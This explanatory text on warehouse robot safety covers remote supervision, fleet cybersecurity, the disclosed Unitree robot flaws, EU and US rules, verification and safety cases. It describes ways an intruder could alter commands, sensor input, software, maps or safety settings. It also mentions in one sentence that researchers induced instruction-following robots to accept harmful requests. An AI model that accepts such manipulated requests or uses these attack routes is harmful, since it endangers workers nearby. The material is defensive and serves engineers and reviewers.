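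The experiment is a good way to study how much warning a driver needs, but it is weak evidence about robot supervisors. Participants knew that a takeover request would come within a minute, whereas a supervisor may go for weeks without an emergency. Seven seconds is also a long warning in a warehouse, where the robot would travel 8.4 m in that time. Unlike a driver, a remote supervisor can't feel the vehicle move and may not hear what is happening around it.

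People who respond quickly don't always respond well, so *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, looks at how long people take, how much time they have and how well the takeover goes. For example, a supervisor who grabs the joystick within a second may still steer the robot into a shelf because they haven't worked out which way it is facing.

One way around the attention problem is to have robots send questions to supervisors, so that supervisors don't have to watch screens. Waymo's remote assistants answer questions from cars and don't monitor them continuously. However, this helps only when the robot detects that it has a problem. For example, mistaking a kneeling picker for a box would not trigger a question.

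### Supervision in name only

A deployer may write "supervisor monitors robots" in the hazard log as the measure against a collision. Critics object that this protects the company more than the picker. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a supervisor a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, even if the design gave them little chance to prevent the accident. After the Tempe collision, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber.

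Supervisors can be at fault, for example if they watch a film instead of the robots. But an employer who asks one person to watch 20 robots for eight hours can predict that their attention will lapse. A fair test is whether an alert, trained person could have prevented the accident with the information and time available. If a picker steps out 2 m in front of a robot, no remote supervisor could have prevented the accident, and the fault lies in the design.

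Companies also differ in how they respond to mistakes. Aurora investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or procedures. Waymo's letter to Markey describes "instant decertification for mistakes", followed by retraining. This rule keeps people who have made mistakes away from live work, but it could make staff reluctant to report that a confusing screen nearly caused a mistake.

### When supervision works

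Supervision works best for decisions that can wait. If a robot with a torn carton has stopped clear of the fire exit, the supervisor can take two minutes to look at the camera images and call a picker. The robot has to stay safe however long the supervisor takes to respond. Aurora formally requires its trucks to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no one responds to their request.

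Supervisors also need spare time. Zoox, the robotaxi company, said in its letter to Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can move work to another centre, bring in more people or reduce the number of taxis available. The warehouse could likewise park some of its robots whenever the wait for help exceeds two minutes. The supervisor needs the authority to do this without asking a manager who is worried about late orders.

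Tesla's remote staff typically work 7.5 hours at their desks, with breaks, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts. Outsiders can't tell which arrangement works better, because all seven companies refused to disclose even how often their staff intervene.

### Losing the connection

If a remotely driven robot loses its link to the operator, nobody is in control. The Machinery Regulation requires a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically if it detects no validation signal, a message showing that the link still works, within a set time. If the time limit is 0.5 s, a robot moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 13 cm before it registers the loss, and one moving at 1.2 m/s travels 60 cm. A shorter limit is safer, but brief gaps in the radio signal may then stop the robot repeatedly.

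An autonomous robot still has its own scanner, so stopping at once isn't always the best response. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. The warehouse robots could drive slowly to marked waiting spots away from fire exits. But it's unclear whether the EU rule against operating without an active supervisory function allows this last short journey, so the integrator should ask the manufacturer how its design meets the rule.

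When a robot reconnects, it may receive old commands that are no longer safe to follow. If a "drive forward" command has been stuck in the network for 20 seconds, a picker may have knelt in front of the robot since the supervisor sent it. Every command therefore needs an expiry time, and the robot should discard any that arrive late. The link also needs protection against hijacking.

### Handing control back

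After a supervisor has steered a robot around an obstacle, there can be a moment when neither is driving. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) sets out steps, based on experts' descriptions, that help prevent this. The remote operator guides the vehicle into a safe state, asks it to resume autonomous driving, and monitors it until both disconnect.

For the warehouse robot, the handover could work like this:

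1. The supervisor stops the robot in a clear part of the aisle.
2. The robot checks its position, scanner and brakes.
3. The supervisor marks the obstacle on the fleet's map, so that the robot doesn't drive straight back to it.
4. The supervisor offers control, and the robot confirms that it has accepted.
5. A light on the robot changes colour to show pickers that it is driving itself again.
6. The supervisor watches until the robot has left the area.

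If the robot doesn't confirm, it stays where it is and the supervisor remains responsible for it. Takeovers should also start from a standstill. Tesla requires a car to be stopped before its staff can steer it, and also checks the connection quality and the car's condition.

### A drill for the control room

A deployer can test these arrangements in one evening, with nobody in the aisles. Someone switches off the wireless network while the robots are moving and notes where each one stops. After the network returns, all 20 robots request help at once, and an observer measures how long the last one waits for an answer. This time is more useful than the average wait on an ordinary day, which can be short even if the control room can't cope with a power cut.

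Approvals need a separate test. The deployer can mix a few bad proposals into a simulated shift, such as a route through an aisle that is closed for cleaning. If the supervisor approves them all, they may have too many requests to read properly, or the screen may not show that the aisle is closed. The approval log can also provide evidence that a supervisor isn't checking proposals. If they accepted 500 in a row, each within a second, they probably weren't checking them.

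## Protecting commands, software and data from attack

If a supervisor can restart or reroute a robot over the network, an intruder who breaks into the network may be able to do the same. Yang and colleagues list this kind of security among the needs that physical machines have and purely digital AI does not. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity.

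### How an intrusion becomes an injury

An attack on the warehouse fleet could target any of five things.

| What the intruder changes | What could happen in the warehouse | What may still protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | A false "resume" order sends a robot off while a technician is changing a wheel | The padlocked switch that cuts motor power |
| Sensor input | False readings show an empty aisle | A second sensor of a different kind; low speed and force |
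| Software | The robot no longer reacts to its collision sensor | A separate safety controller |
| Maps | A fire exit becomes a waiting spot | The scanner still stops the robot for people, but the exit is blocked |
| Safety settings | The protective zone shrinks from 2.08 m to 60 cm | Very little, until someone checks the setting |

The changed zone would be easy to overlook, because 60 cm is the robot's stopping distance and looks plausible on a settings page. But a 60 cm zone doesn't allow for the picker's movement. If a picker walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap closes by 56 cm in the 0.2 s before the brakes act, and the robot hits them at almost its full speed of 1.2 m/s.

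Attacks can also affect the whole fleet at once. An intruder who has changed one robot's settings may be able to copy the change to all 20 within minutes. Scanners, by contrast, wear out at different times, so two robots are very unlikely to lose their protection in the same hour.

Researchers have also induced robots that follow spoken or written instructions to accept harmful requests.

Stolen data can do harm even if the attacker never moves a robot. The fleet's cameras record how fast each picker works, and its maps could show a burglar where the doors and the expensive stock are. The simplest protection is to keep less data, for example by deleting images after a day unless they belong to a safety record.

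### Building the defences

Each robot first needs its own secret key, which identifies it and is hard to copy. If all 20 robots share one key, a thief who extracts it from a stolen robot can impersonate any of them. With separate keys, the deployer can cancel the stolen robot's key and keep the other 19 robots working. Supervisors and technicians need personal accounts for the same reason.

Robots can check that a command came from the fleet software. The software uses a secret key, which it shares with the robot, to calculate a code from the command, and sends the two together. The robot repeats the calculation and discards the command if the codes differ. Each command should also name the robot it is for and carry a number that goes up every time. Otherwise an intruder could record a genuine "resume" command and replay it later.

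Safety engineers already add check codes to messages to catch errors caused by electrical interference, but these codes do little against an attacker. The formula for calculating them is public and uses no secret, so anyone who changes "stop" to "go" can calculate a matching code.

Software updates need a digital signature. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If even one byte has changed, the check fails and the robot rejects the update. The robot should repeat the check whenever it starts. Maps, safety settings and learned components need signatures too.

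Robots should reject older versions of their software, because an attacker could reinstall a correctly signed version that has a known flaw. But if a new update makes the robots brake late, the deployer needs the old version back quickly. The manufacturer can make this possible by signing the old software again under a new version number, provided it doesn't have a serious security flaw. A signature shows only who issued an update, so somebody still has to assess whether it is safe.

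None of this helps if an intruder controls the fleet server, because the server's commands carry valid codes. The protective stop therefore has to work independently of the network. The scanner connects by wire to a separate safety controller, which can trigger the brakes on its own. This controller reports to the fleet software but accepts no network command that would weaken its protection. To shrink the protective zone, a technician has to plug in a cable and turn a key on the robot. With this design, an intruder could send every robot to the wrong aisle, but the robots would still stop for pickers.

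Separation makes routine changes slower. At 15 minutes per robot, adjusting the whole fleet takes five hours instead of a few seconds, so managers will ask for a remote option. A reasonable compromise is to allow remote changes that lower the speed limit or enlarge the zone, but not changes that raise the limit or shrink the zone.

Logs help people notice an attack and find out what it changed. Each robot should record logins, rejected commands, updates and changes to safety settings. It should copy these records to another computer within seconds, because an intruder who controls the robot can delete the originals. Someone also has to act on the records, so the supervisor should get an alert if, for example, a safety setting changes at 3 am, when no technician is on shift.

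Outsiders often find security flaws before the manufacturer does. The manufacturer therefore needs a published address for reports, staff who answer them, and a promise not to sue people who report flaws in good faith. It also needs a way to tell deployers how to protect themselves until a fix is ready.

### Stopping without a password

Security checks can delay an emergency stop, so designers let anyone nearby stop a robot but restrict who can restart it. A picker whose sleeve has caught in the robot's arm has no time to log in. If logging in took ten seconds, a robot at top speed would travel 12 m in that time.

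| Action | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Press the stop button on the robot | Anyone, with no login |
| Press stop on a wireless handset | Anyone holding it; the handset identifies itself to the robot automatically |
| Stop robots from the control room | A supervisor who logged in at the start of the shift; the button still works when the screen locks |
| Reset and restart a robot | Authorised staff, after checking the area |
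| Shrink the protective zone or raise the speed limit | An authorised technician, at the robot |

People can abuse a stop control that is open to everyone. A visitor may press buttons for fun, and someone with a radio jammer could halt every robot that stops when it loses its handset's signal. In most aisles this only wastes time, which is acceptable for a stop that always works. But letting anyone on the internet send a stop command would go too far, because a saboteur could halt the fleet from another country and the pickers would be no safer.

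Once a handset's digital certificate expires, the robot may reject stop signals from that handset. The robot should treat an expired certificate like a lost signal and stop.

A reviewer can ask the manufacturer to demonstrate these defences on one robot in an empty aisle. The robot should reject a replayed copy of an earlier command, an update with one altered byte, and a network request to shrink its protective zone. All three attempts should appear in the log. The reviewer should also lock the control room screen and check that pressing stop still works. The reviewer can test the reporting channel by writing to it and timing the reply.

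### The flaw in Unitree's legged robots

On 20 September 2025, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in the Chinese company Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that an intruder within wireless range could gain complete control of a robot and use it to take over others nearby. The intruder could also steal data and block later updates. One cause was that many robots shared the same secret, a weakness that individual keys are meant to prevent.

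The timeline below combines IEEE Spectrum's account with AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a security group's notice about part of the flaw.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 May | The researchers first contact Unitree |
| 20 July | Unitree indicates that a repair may take years |
| 20 September | The researchers publish the flaw |
| 29 September | Unitree announces that it has completed most of the fixes and will release them soon |
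| 7 October | AHA! confirms that recent updates do not repair the part it tracks |

At least part of the flaw was therefore still unfixed 146 days after the first report. Publishing the flaw gave owners a reason to isolate their robots, but it also helped potential attackers. After four months and a warning that repair could take years, the researchers had few other ways to protect owners, though they could have published fewer technical details. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth.

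A maker's assurance that its robots are free of one flaw is little evidence that they are free of others. In April 2025, after a backdoor was found in an older model, Unitree said its newer robots were more secure and unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Six weeks later, the researchers contacted the company about the new flaw, which was in those newer robots.

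Accounts also differ on what the robots transmit. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw*, Unitree says its robots work offline by default and, when connected, send only basic data, such as serial numbers, to servers in Singapore or the local region. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that he had found undisclosed transmissions to China that could include sound and images. A deployer can monitor the robot's network traffic to see where it sends data, although encryption may hide the contents.

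Unitree responded better to a later report. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes new flaws in the G1 that could let an intruder alter its perception and movement or disable its collision detection. The company fixed the part of the problem in its online service within about two months and paid the researcher $5,000. But *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 owners still had no confirmed fix for the robot's own software.

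An intruder who has changed a G1's software may also be able to block stop messages from an external safety controller.

### What EU law requires, and when

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazardous situation, and the control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one. The machine must show which safety software is installed and collect evidence of any changes to it. A log of new safety software versions must be kept for five years after each upload. The Regulation doesn't prescribe methods such as digital signatures, so manufacturers have to justify their own choices.

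The Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, covers most products that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers that violate it face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Manufacturer's duty under the Cyber Resilience Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw or that a severe security incident has occurred, and send details within 72 hours | 11 September 2026 |
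| Assess security risks, control access, and sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws | 11 December 2027 |
| Repair flaws and provide security updates, normally free, for at least five years or for the product's expected life if that is shorter | 11 December 2027 |
| List the product's software components and provide a contact for reporting flaws | 11 December 2027 |

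The 24-hour rule applies only once attackers are using a flaw, so a researcher's report doesn't trigger it by itself. The rule also covers robots sold before December 2027, but most of the other duties apply to those robots only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A warehouse that buys robots in March 2027 should therefore have a contract that requires security updates for as long as it plans to keep them, even if that is ten years.

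### The US listing of foreign-made robots

The United States has taken a different approach, based on where a robot is made. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. New models on the list can't get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before they can be sold in the country. The FCC (2026) quotes a finding by national security agencies that foreign actors could use such robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". It also cites the danger of relying on foreign supply chains. The FCC says the law required it to add the robots once it received this finding.

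The listing covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) and have sensors, a network connection and control software, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). It excludes fixed industrial arms, but the warehouse robot's arm is on a moving base. Under guidance from August 2026, the listing may cover even vehicles that follow set paths.

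The listing doesn't cover a robot made in the US if American components account for more than 65% of its total component cost. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) and Crowell & Moring give the threshold from 2029 as 75%, but K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) gives 70%. The 75% figure matches the federal purchasing rule on which the listing relies. Other makers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028, but they must submit plans for moving production to the US.

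The restrictions apply only to new models. People can keep using robots they own, shops can keep selling models that already have authorisation, and federal agencies can still buy foreign robots, according to an FCC fact sheet (FCC, 2026). The listing would also have blocked security updates for existing models, but the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) permits them until at least 1 January 2029. Hardware changes need a separate waiver. The FCC first granted one for a robot in October 2026, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

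Supporters can point to real incidents. K&L Gates report that the security agencies cited the Unitree flaws and a 2026 case in which an outsider gained access to thousands of household robots. Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* argues that the US has acted before foreign robots become as embedded as foreign telecoms equipment did. It also welcomes the protected market for American makers. One of those makers, Standard Bots, lobbied for such a measure and stands to gain from it.

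In *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), robotics adviser Georg Stieler said the listing could cut American startups and researchers off from cheap robots before comparable Western ones exist. He noted that years of restrictions on Chinese drones had not produced a competitive American maker of mass-market consumer drones. American robot makers also depend on foreign motors, batteries and magnets. *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) reported a survey of 14 companies in which six considered the measure beneficial and six considered it harmful, but the sample is too small to represent the industry.

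The best security argument for considering a robot's origin is that technical defences can't stop a manufacturer from misusing its own access. If a government forces a company to send out a harmful update, the update will carry a valid signature. Robert Little, another industry adviser, thinks this is why the administration did not simply ban individual Chinese companies. But that reasoning doesn't explain why the listing also covers robots from allied countries. And as Sidley point out, the basic test depends on where the robot and its parts were made, not where its software was written, so a robot built in Ohio from American parts can run software from anywhere and stay off the list.

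The listing also leaves existing robots in place, including any with known flaws, and it would not cover American-made robots that all share one password. A US deployer therefore still has to check whether each robot has its own key, who can sign its updates and whether its protective stop works without the network.

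## Testing the robot and making the case that it is safe

Before pickers share an aisle with the warehouse robot, the deployer needs good reason to believe that its scanner, brakes, speed limits and software will work together. Engineers can prove properties of the robot's logic mathematically, run its software in a simulated warehouse, and test the real machine. Someone then has to turn the results into an argument that an outsider can check.

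### Proofs, simulations and trials

Formal verification uses mathematics to check a robot's design against safety rules. An engineer describes the robot as a set of states, such as "driving" and "stopped", and the events that move it between them. A program called a model checker then follows every possible sequence of events until it finds no new states. If a sequence breaks a safety rule, the program prints it as a counterexample.

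Suppose the robot must never drive while anyone is in its protective zone. The model checker might find a sequence in which one picker enters the zone, the robot stops, a second picker enters, the first leaves, and the robot drives off because its software marks the zone as empty after one departure. Testers could work for months without trying that sequence.

A formal proof that a robot follows a safety rule covers only a model of the robot, and it doesn't show that the rule is a good one. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a nuclear inspection robot that stops where it is when radiation passes a critical threshold, then waits for recovery. A model checker can prove that the modelled robot always stops, but not that stopping there is wise, since people may have to fetch the robot from a place they need to avoid.

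Writing the rule exactly is useful in itself. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) points out that "a robot should not collide with obstacles" leaves room for interpretation, which is acceptable in a test but not in a proof. In the warehouse, somebody would have to decide whether a picker who walks into a parked robot has caused a collision.

In simulation, engineers run the robot's software in a virtual warehouse, where they can repeat a near miss 10,000 times overnight with different speeds and positions without endangering anyone. Physical trials include conditions that the simulation's designers forgot, but each trial takes time, and there are limits on what engineers may try with people present.

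| Method | How much it covers | What it can show about a kneeling picker | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Every sequence of events in the model | The order to stop always follows a detection | The scanner doesn't detect the picker |
| Simulation | Thousands of chosen or random scenes | The robot stops for pickers in many positions | Dust, wear and reflections that nobody modelled |
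| Physical trial | Dozens or hundreds of scenes | This robot stopped for this dummy on this floor | Anything outside those scenes |

Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to be cautious with formal methods for autonomous robots and to combine them with testing. Proofs can leave parts of a robot unverified, as the proofs for the Safe-ROS inspection robot did with its brakes and laser.

### Learning from disagreements

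Corroborative verification applies several methods to the same requirement and investigates when their results differ. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) tests this on a robot that hands a table leg to a person. The person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure have to be right before the robot lets go. The team built a probabilistic model by hand, ran the robot's real code with a simulated co-worker, and experimented with the actual robot. The results differed at first, so the team refined its models and requirements until the results matched.

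When proofs, simulations and physical tests disagree, the mistake may be in the model, the simulation, the test equipment or the wording of the requirement. Suppose a proof shows that the warehouse robot's brakes always act within 0.2 s, but in one of 200 physical trials they take 0.5 s. The engineers find that a busy internal network delayed the message to the brakes. They had assumed in their model that messages always arrive on time. At top speed, the extra 0.3 s increases the required separation distance from 2.08 m to 2.92 m. After adding late messages to the model, the engineers can use the model checker to look for other places where a delay is dangerous, which 200 more trials might not reveal.

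Simulations can be wrong by a wide margin. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) measured how long robots spent in zones graded by risk, first in a detailed simulation and then in real trials. The average time for a robot in the red zone was 46 s in simulation and 73 s in reality. For several robots in the amber zone at once, the average was 11 s in simulation and 44 s in reality. The real figures are rough because they come from only five trials, but the simulation understated the risk in every comparison, so a limit based on it alone would have been too optimistic.

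Agreement between methods can also mislead. If engineers adjust a simulation until it reproduces five trials, the match does not show that the simulation can predict other trials. A better check is to record what the adjusted simulation predicts for a new trial before running it. The methods may also all share a mistake, such as testing a requirement that leaves out kneeling people.

The approach is still hard to apply to a whole robot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, lists extending it beyond narrowly defined joint tasks as an open problem. The report also describes a robot arm for grasping space debris, which had 20 formal requirements. Some of these seemed to be met in simulation until tests exposed the limits of the physical hardware.

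### A robot among the strawberries

A farm robot from Norway illustrates the benefits and limits of a proof. The robot drives along rows of strawberry plants and treats them with ultraviolet light, which kills mildew but can injure people's eyes. Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025), in *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS*, checked how its safety controller responds to people. The required response depends on how close the person is and whether they are trained. The distances below come from a companion study of the same robot.

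| Distance | Trained person | Untrained person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7 m (green) | Sound an alert | Sound an alert and slow down |
| 3 to 7 m (yellow) | Sound an alert and slow down | Turn off the lamp and stop |
| Less than 3 m (red) | Turn off the lamp and stop | Turn off the lamp and stop |

The team drew the controller in RoboChart, a notation for robot software in which every diagram has an exact mathematical meaning. A tool translated the diagrams into a formal language that can represent time. The model checker FDR then searched the model for any timed sequence of events that the requirements did not allow. The controller had to complete each response within two of the model's time units after a detection. FDR also checked that the controller could not get stuck and that the same input always produced the same response.

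Every check passed within seconds. The study therefore reports no specific design fault, although its summary says that the method helps to find design problems early. RoboStar's *Exploration*, a report on another robot modelled with the same tools, supports that claim better. The robot's developers went through several versions before one met all the requirements, including a rule that the robot stops when it receives a command.

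The farm robot's proof covers only what the robot does after the camera software has classified a person. In laboratory tests the classifier was right 94% of the time. If it mistakes an untrained visitor 5 m away for a trained worker, the robot slows down and leaves the lamp on, which is the correct response to a trained worker under the proof. The proof also assumes that the detection input changes at most once per time unit, so it doesn't cover a second person who appears almost immediately after the first.

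The team considered 94% ample because its earlier analysis had set a threshold of 70%. That analysis, *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025), calculated the probability that someone enters the red zone while the robot is moving between rows. The researchers assumed that someone aware of the danger enters the green, yellow and red zones with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and someone less aware with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. On a single approach without turning back, the more aware person reaches the red zone 7.5% of the time and the less aware person almost 25%. The model is useful for comparing a better camera with a better warning system, but its absolute risk figures are only as reliable as these guesses.

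The researchers also put the robot in a polytunnel for simulated treatment, but they don't report how many times it stopped correctly there. They generated software monitors from the requirements to check the robot's behaviour while it works. Science Norway describes the university's general approach as testing in simulation, then in the laboratory, and only then in controlled field conditions. This order makes sense because the robot has already passed a safer stage before people are exposed to it in the next.

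### What a clean record is worth

Manufacturers often cite hours of operation without an accident. How much these hours show depends on a short calculation. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in *n* hours is:

e^(−λ*n*)

A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given the robot less than a 5% chance of its clean record. The highest rate that survives is the one for which e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives λ*n* = 3.0, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is:

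λ = 3/*n*

| Hours without a dangerous failure | Highest rate not ruled out, per million hours | Equivalent for the warehouse's 20 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (one robot for about five weeks) | 6,000 | 600 failures a year |
| 65,000 | 46 | 4.6 a year |
| 100,000 (the whole fleet for a year) | 30 | 3 a year |
| 3 million (the whole fleet for 30 years) | 1 | 1 every ten years |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be much lower. But after a faultless five-week trial, a buyer can't yet tell an excellent robot from one that would fail dangerously 600 times a year across the fleet.

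The second row is roughly the number of hours Agility's Digit humanoids had logged by September 2026. Even if the robots had no dangerous failures in that time, those hours would support a claim of no better than about 46 dangerous failures per million hours, and only for work behind barriers. Claims Journal reports that Digit 5 has redesigned legs, so its predecessors' hours probably should not count in full.

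If one dangerous failure occurs in *n* hours instead of none, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. A manufacturer that hoped to show a rate of at most one per million hours would then need 4.7 million hours instead of three million. This tempts the manufacturer to reclassify the failure as "not dangerous", which is a good reason to define a dangerous failure before the count begins.

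The formula also assumes that the hours ahead will resemble the hours already logged, but hours logged during a quiet summer don't represent a Christmas rush. The total leaves out any near miss that nobody notices.

The same rule applies to individual trials. If a robot stops for a dummy 300 times out of 300, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it meets the warehouse's limit of one missed person in 20 million encounters would take 60 million trials without a miss. At one a minute, day and night, these would take 114 years. A thousand simulated robots, each meeting ten people a minute, could finish in 100 hours, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated scanner resembled the real one.

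### Claim, argument and evidence

No deployer can wait 30 years, so they have to combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot stops within 60 cm". The evidence for it might be 50 measured stops. The argument is the reason those 50 are enough, for example that they used the heaviest carton, the most worn brakes and the smoothest floor that the operating domain allows.

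Developers using the SACE method from the University of York build the safety case in eight stages. Hawkins and colleagues expect them to go back to earlier stages whenever they find a problem in a later one.

1. Define the operating context. Developers describe where the robot will work, what it does by itself and which situations it will meet.
2. Identify the hazardous scenarios, using hazard analysis.
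3. Set out how the whole robot must behave to be safe. A suitable rule is "stop before reaching a person", not "apply the brakes", because nobody has yet decided how the robot will stop. This stage can also define a smaller domain for a damaged robot. If the warehouse robot's arm camera fails, it might still drive but no longer lift.
4. Divide each rule into requirements for the parts. The scanner has to detect people at a certain distance, the controller has to react within 0.2 s, and the brakes have to slow the robot by 2 m/s². Developers must explain why meeting all three would satisfy the original rule.
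5. Justify the design, including choices such as adding a second detector. Someone who did not produce the design reviews it.
6. Look for dangerous things that the design could do even though it meets every requirement. Hawkins and colleagues suggest extra guide words for this, such as "erroneous but credible", which would fit a scanner that reports a plausible but wrong distance.
7. Show that the robot stays acceptably safe outside its operating domain.
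8. Verify the requirements. Developers choose the mix of proof, simulation and trials, justify it, and record what happened.

Each stage adds to the argument that the robot is safe, and key parts of that argument need a second argument for trusting them. For example, a list of hazards needs to come with a reason to believe it is complete.

SACE starts from a definition of "sufficiently safe" that others must supply, and people don't agree on one. Hawkins and colleagues cite a British consultation that asked whether a driverless car should be as safe as a careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. For the warehouse, the risk classes in the hazard log can serve as the definition, provided the deployer accepts them before seeing the results.

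The method also focuses on a single robot before it enters service. The safety case for a warehouse with 20 robots therefore needs further claims about the fleet, for example that two robots waiting for each other will not block a fire exit. Developers use separate guidance from York to assess learned components.

### When the robot leaves its domain

The seventh stage has its own branch of the safety case because a robot can pass every test inside its domain and still be dangerous just outside it. Conditions may change and put the robot outside its domain, as when a sprinkler goes off. The boundary may also be vague. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot designed for rain but not snow, which has no clear way to classify sleet.

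They ask developers to consider four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and coming back in. In each, the robot might recognise the boundary too early or too late, miss it or detect one that isn't there, or keep its conclusion for too long or not long enough. A warehouse robot that detects a wet floor by wheel slip recognises that boundary too late by design. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the robot can still stop safely from the speed at which it enters the puddle.

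Developers then list every way the robot can switch between driving itself and being under someone else's control, whether inside or outside its domain. Some switches should never happen. For example, if a supervisor steers the warehouse robot onto the loading dock, which is outside its domain, the robot must not start driving itself there. A tester can check this by pushing the robot onto the dock, sending a "resume" command, and confirming that the robot rejects it.

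A robot leaving its domain can hand over to a person, but the handover may take longer than designers expect. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. A warehouse robot at top speed would travel 42 m in that time, so it has to reach a safe state before asking for help.

### A fragment of the warehouse case

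A first attempt at one branch of the warehouse robot's safety case might read like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In aisles 1 to 14, the robot stops before it touches anyone in its path. |
| Argument | The robot has to detect the person, order a stop and brake. Each step works, so the robot stops in time. |
| Evidence for detection | 300 trials with a kneeling dummy and no misses |
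| Evidence for the order to stop | A proof that the order always follows a detection; a safety controller rated at level d |
| Evidence for braking | 50 stops from 1.2 m/s, none longer than 60 cm |
| Assumption | The floor is dry. |

It looks reasonable, and a good reviewer could take it apart in an afternoon.

The claim is false as written. The robot needs 60 cm to stop, so if a picker steps out from behind a rack 50 cm in front of it, it can't stop in time, and more trials won't change that. The claim has to be limited to people who are at least 2.08 m away when the scanner could first detect them. Corners and gaps between racks need a separate claim with a lower speed limit.

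The detection trials are too few to support the argument by themselves. They can't rule out a miss rate as high as 1 in 100, and the fleet passes kneeling pickers about 62,000 times a year, so it could miss them 620 times a year. A stronger argument would start from the scanner's ability to detect any object the size of a knee in its plane. The trials would then only have to confirm that the scanner is at the right height and that no ordinary posture keeps a person out of its plane. The reviewer may find such a posture by lying on the floor to reach under a shelf, with only their legs in the aisle. Their legs could be entirely below the scanner's plane, which is 20 cm above the floor.

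The proof describes a model, so the reviewer asks who compared that model with the software on the robot. The reviewer may find that the proof covers version 3.1, the braking tests used 3.2, and the robots will arrive with 3.4.

The braking tests used new brakes. If wear reduces the deceleration from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 72 cm to stop. The safety case therefore needs a wear limit, test results from brakes worn to that limit, and a named person who checks the brakes.

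The weakest part of the safety case is the claim that the robot stops in time because each step works. The detection trials may have used a parked robot, but vibration at full speed could disturb the scanner. Only trials in which the complete robot carries a carton and drives at a dummy can test whether the steps work together.

### The danger of selective evidence

Critics say safety cases encourage their authors to collect favourable evidence. An engineer who has to show that a robot is safe will look for reasons to believe it, and may never run the test that would show otherwise. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

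The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol plane. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that work on the plane's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers can also be selective without one, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. SACE includes some protection against selectivity. Developers must record the test cases and required results in a plan, and log everything they do, including problems and fixes. Independent reviewers also examine the hazards and the design.

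The reply is partly right, but a log contains only what people enter in it, and a reviewer who depends on the manufacturer for work may not question it closely. The deployer can add two inexpensive safeguards. One is to ask for every test result, including failures, and compare the number of results with the number of tests planned. The other is to pay someone to argue in writing that the robot is too dangerous to use, and to require an answer to each point. If that person is free to look anywhere and finds nothing in a week, that is useful evidence that the robot is safe.

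### What independent assessors look for

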